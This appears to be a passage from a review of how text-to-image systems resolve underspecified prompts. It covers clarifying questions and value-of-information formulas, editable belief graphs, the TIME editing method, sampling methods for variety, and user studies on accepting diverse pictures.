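Asking the user avoids guesswork, but it fails when the user doesn't know the answer either. It also can't cover everything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt specifying every detail of a picture might have to be as large as the picture.

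### Three prompts

| Rule | "a nurse" | "a village in 1350" | "the signing of the US Declaration of Independence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest case | A woman every time | Probably thatched European cottages every time | White men, perhaps copied from a famous painting |
| Real frequencies | Mostly women, with a share that depends on the country | Mostly villages in Asia, where most people lived | White men |
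| Even spread | Half women, half men | As many villages from thinly populated regions as from crowded ones | Women and people of colour who weren't there |
| Probable intent | Depends on the purpose, such as a recruitment poster | Europe, if the user has been writing about the Black Death there | White men, unless the user is designing a play |
| Ask | Useful if the purpose is unclear | "Where?" is useful, but the user may not know about the roofs | No need to ask who signed |

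Every rule produces an acceptable picture of the nurse, and the rules differ only in the mix of pictures they produce over many requests. The village is harder because the prompt fixes the date but leaves the place open. Once the system has chosen a place, historical facts limit much of the rest. For example, a European village of 1350 can't have potatoes or maize in its fields, because both arrived from the Americas later.

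Choosing the most likely picture can fail even in a seemingly easy case, such as the signing of the Declaration of Independence. People often mistake John Trumbull's painting in the US Capitol for the signing, but it shows the drafting committee presenting its text to Congress in June 1776. Most of the delegates signed in August. A model that copied this familiar picture would include the right men but show the wrong event.

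No single rule handles all three prompts, but a system could apply several in order. It would first fill in whatever the facts settle, looking them up if necessary, as fact-augmented prompting does. It would then use the conversation to work out what the user wants, and ask a question if the answer would change the picture and the user probably knows it. Only the details still open, such as the nurse's sex, need a rule for how often each option should appear. Whether that rule should match the workforce, match the population or split the options evenly depends on what the pictures are for, and can't be settled by measurement.

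### One picture can't show a distribution

A single image of one nurse can't match a target such as 10% male. Fairness therefore has to be judged from the system's output over many requests, which an auditor can count but an ordinary user never sees.

Each picture has to be accurate. If a system draws the signing correctly 99 times and puts a woman among the signers the hundredth time, the 99 accurate pictures don't help the person who received the false one.

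The two demands can also conflict. In the nurse example, always drawing a woman gave the best chance of guessing correctly in each picture but the worst mix across pictures. A developer who cares about both has to decide which one applies to each prompt.

Some systems try to show the whole mix of people in every picture. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the new pictures often showed several people where the originals had shown one. "A CEO" became a diverse group around a conference table. This makes the variety visible, but the user asked for one person. The approach works better for a prompt such as "the nurses of a large hospital", where one picture has room for many people.

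### Asking a useful question

M R and colleagues calculate the value of a question as the improvement that its answer makes possible:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is the description the system sends to the image model, and U measures how well the result serves the user. E is an average over what the system doesn't know. Suppose a user is equally likely to want an oak or a pine table and won't accept the other. Guessing succeeds half the time and asking always succeeds, so the question is worth 0.5. If the system is 90% sure of the wood, the question is worth 0.1, and if the user doesn't care, it is worth nothing. In a furniture catalogue's picture of a family at breakfast, the wood might matter more than the food.

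The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of pictures, split each into details, hid some and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second language model, which was given the full description, played the user. It answered only what Qwen3-8B asked, and in some sessions it simulated a user running out of patience. Qwen3-8B then wrote a final description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details it had recovered.

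In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match reference images significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. But these participants could answer any question about the image they wanted by looking at the reference, while someone who just wants "a nurse" may have no answer to most questions.

An earlier paper, *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), describes three agents built at Google DeepMind from Gemini 1.5 and the image model Imagen 3, without further training. The first scored each missing detail by multiplying its importance by its entropy, then asked about the detail with the highest score. The second gave a language model the list of uncertain details and let it write the question. The third relied on the conversation and a few written principles,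 such as not asking for the same information twice.

The third agent did best on most measures. After it asked a simulated user 15 questions, its VQAScore for the full description was 0.78 on photographs from COCO, compared with 0.30 for a system that generated an image directly from the short prompt. On a set of artistic scenes, the scores were 0.96 and 0.35. Some of the gains levelled off after about ten questions, but that is still a lot of questions for someone who wants one picture. Raters also marked problems, such as excessive length, in up to 14% of an agent's questions.

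The human ratings favor the agents only modestly. Raters chose an agent's picture as closest in content to the target in 79–87% of cases, depending on the dataset, but random choices would have given 75%, because three of the four pictures in each comparison came from agents. On one dataset, the third agent won 24% of the comparisons on content and the ordinary system won 22%.

Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users, and 91% thought that clarifying questions could help them or were likely to. Some systems, however, rule out questions at the rewriting stage. The instructions that *Lens* gives its prompt rewriter include "Do not ask questions", so the rewriter has to settle any detail it adds without asking the user.

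### Showing the assumptions

A system can also show its guesses and let the user correct them before it draws. Hahn and colleagues' agents show an editable "belief graph", a diagram of the things that might appear in the picture, with a probability for each detail. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork.

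The probabilities come from a language model's reading of the prompt, not from counts of what the image model draws. The graph could therefore show an even chance that a nurse is male, even if the image model draws a woman every time the final prompt doesn't specify the nurse's sex.

*DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the defaults from pictures instead. Stable Diffusion generates five pictures for a prompt, the classifier FairFace estimates the sex, race and age of the people in them, and charts show the results. The user then chooses a target: equal shares, the mix in the US population, particular groups, or a point on a slider between the model's own mix and equal shares. For each picture, the program picks labels such as "female person" at random according to the target, and steers the generation towards them while trying to preserve the composition.

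In a study with 18 people, five chose the US population as the target, five chose particular groups, and four couldn't decide between the US population and equal shares. Their choices also changed with the prompt, so a developer who sets one target for everyone will disappoint many users.

The editing caused several problems. Participants noticed that people in the edited pictures looked worse, and that the race labels were often wrong. The equal targets also applied to age, so when a designer asked for a varied set of children doing science experiments, one child became an older woman. And because labels are assigned at random, all five people in a set will have the same sex one time in 16, even with an equal target. One participant suggested fixing the number of pictures for each group in advance.

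*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a simpler method. The user picks a target, and a language model writes a separate prompt, such as "a doctor with dark skin", for each group. Stable Diffusion then generates images from those prompts. This needs no change to the image model, but the user has to know in advance which attribute to balance.

Even when people can edit a system's assumptions, they may not do it often. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a tool with 64 people that asked questions with visual answers and kept an editable list of requirements. Users edited the list directly in only 13% of interactions. Choosing an answer takes less effort than rewriting a list, so if an interface relies on users to find and correct wrong defaults, many will probably go uncorrected.

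### Editing a default inside the model

Developers can change a default for everyone without retraining the model. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called TIME, short for Text-to-Image Model Editing. The developer supplies a plain prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a more specific one, such as "a pack of blue roses". The model's text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it, so "roses" has a slightly different list in each prompt. The cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the picture, multiply these lists by matrices. TIME changes each matrix so that the plain word produces nearly what the word in the specific prompt used to produce. It finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

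Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where W is the old matrix, cᵢ is the list for word i in the plain prompt, and cᵢ* is the list for the same word in the specific prompt. The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and λ sets how strongly. The problem has an exact solution, so an edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about 0.4 seconds and changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

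| Pictures with the intended result, across 104 edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt shows the new detail | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts show the new detail | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Prompts that should not change keep the old detail | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The last row shows the main drawback. An edit that makes dogs green, for example, may also turn some cats green. General image quality, as measured by FID, hardly changed.

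Orgad and colleagues also used TIME to balance the number of men and women in images of 35 occupations, with a separate λ for each occupation. The average imbalance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women in images of farmers rose from 2% to 50%, but some edits overcorrected. The share fell from 85% to 35% for teachers and rose from 29% to 62% for lawyers. Editing all the occupations at once reduced the average imbalance only to 0.48, because a change to software developers also affected chief executives.

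The edited model still responded to context, drawing only women for "a pregnant doctor". Historical prompts are harder, because nothing in "a soldier in 1943" contradicts a new default as plainly as "pregnant" does. An edit to "soldier" is meant to spread to related prompts, so it could produce the same kind of false picture as a hidden diversity instruction.

### Restoring variety during sampling

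Current models still give similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) generated ten pictures for each of 50 captions and calculated each set's Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different pictures it contains. GPT Image 2 averaged 2.37, FLUX.2-flex 2.64 and MAI-Image-2.5 3.23. The paper's method samples from a statistical model of attributes to make the pictures differ.

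Asking for variety in the prompt doesn't reliably work. In a study of the design tool *POET* (2025), participants who asked for more varied characters still got only figures resembling Superman.

Several methods change the starting noise instead. *It's Never Too Late* adjusts the noise for a whole set of pictures over repeated rounds so that the results differ more. Each round takes extra computation, and one test used 25. That test also rewarded quality using HPS, the preference model that turned most non-White people White in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Rewarding differences between pictures may offset this tendency, but a general variety score wouldn't show whether it did. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) also adjusts the noise and reports more variety in three versions of Stable Diffusion, with competitive prompt-following.

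Other work tries to add variety with less computation or less loss of quality. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) calculates how the output responds to small changes in the input, then uses the result to produce any number of varied pictures. Sometimes it needs to do this calculation only once per prompt. *TPSO* (2025) adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, which raised one measure of variety from 1.10 to 4.18 with little extra time and no reported loss of quality. *Enhancing Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation Without Compromising Fidelity* (Li et al., 2025) guides the model with reference pictures that a program selects for balance. Its measure of demographic diversity rose 2.47-fold, but the method needs a suitable collection of pictures to select from.

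*DiverseVAR* (2025), which works with autoregressive models, reports slightly worse prompt-following. It attributes this to sampling further from the most probable pictures, which is also how it gains variety. Rewriting the prompt preserved quality but added much less variety.

If a system moves away from the most probable picture of "a nurse", it may show a man, or it may only change the background. For the signing of the Declaration of Independence, the most probable people are the correct ones, so varying them can only make the picture worse. Methods that vary a chosen attribute are safer. *T-DIG* (2026) lets users describe what should vary, though it warns that someone could use this to produce stereotyped pictures. Training with a diversity reward can also be selective. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a model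 trained to vary race didn't add people to landscapes and other scenes without them.

### When people accept diversity they didn't request

People don't necessarily prefer pictures with fewer stereotypes. Barve and colleagues showed 17 people in the US pairs of picture sets, one generated from the original prompt and one from GPT-4o's rewrite of it. Rewriting had reduced the researchers' measure of stereotyping by 51–69%, depending on the type of prompt. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the pictures from the rewritten prompt 72 times and those from the original 66 times, and had no clear preference in the other 15.

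This near-tie doesn't reflect only people's views on diversity, because the rewriting mostly changed settings and props. A Bangladeshi person moved from a market to a city or an office, but "a musician" was still a Black man with a guitar. Participants also often chose the picture they found more familiar or attractive. One said the original pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women, were what they expected, but they preferred the varied set after seeing it.

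Shaw and colleagues had participants make collages with four different tools, and found that people accepted unexpected pictures when they could see a reason for them. Participants could replace any of the ten pictures in their collage. They replaced an average of 3.1 when using the tool that explained alternative interpretations, but only 1.7 when using the tool that added diversity without explanation. One person hesitated to include women of colour in a collage about women's suffrage because many American suffrage leaders held racist views, but changed their mind after reading that Black women had led their own suffrage organisations.

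Sometimes participants came up with their own reasons to accept a diverse image. When the tool that diversified images without explanation showed a Syrian refugee in Germany as a woman in a healthcare setting, one participant wondered whether 12 years was long enough to qualify as a doctor and decided it was. Another liked a mixed crowd worshipping Jesus because it matched what they knew of Christians. The same tool's pictures of the signing of the Declaration met resistance because no such reason was available.

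Participants sometimes rejected a picture even when they saw a good reason to include it. One participant making a collage of "an Arab person" at first wanted to include a picture of a Sudanese Arab because the collage had nobody like that. The participant then rejected it as too unfamiliar, without disputing that it was accurate.
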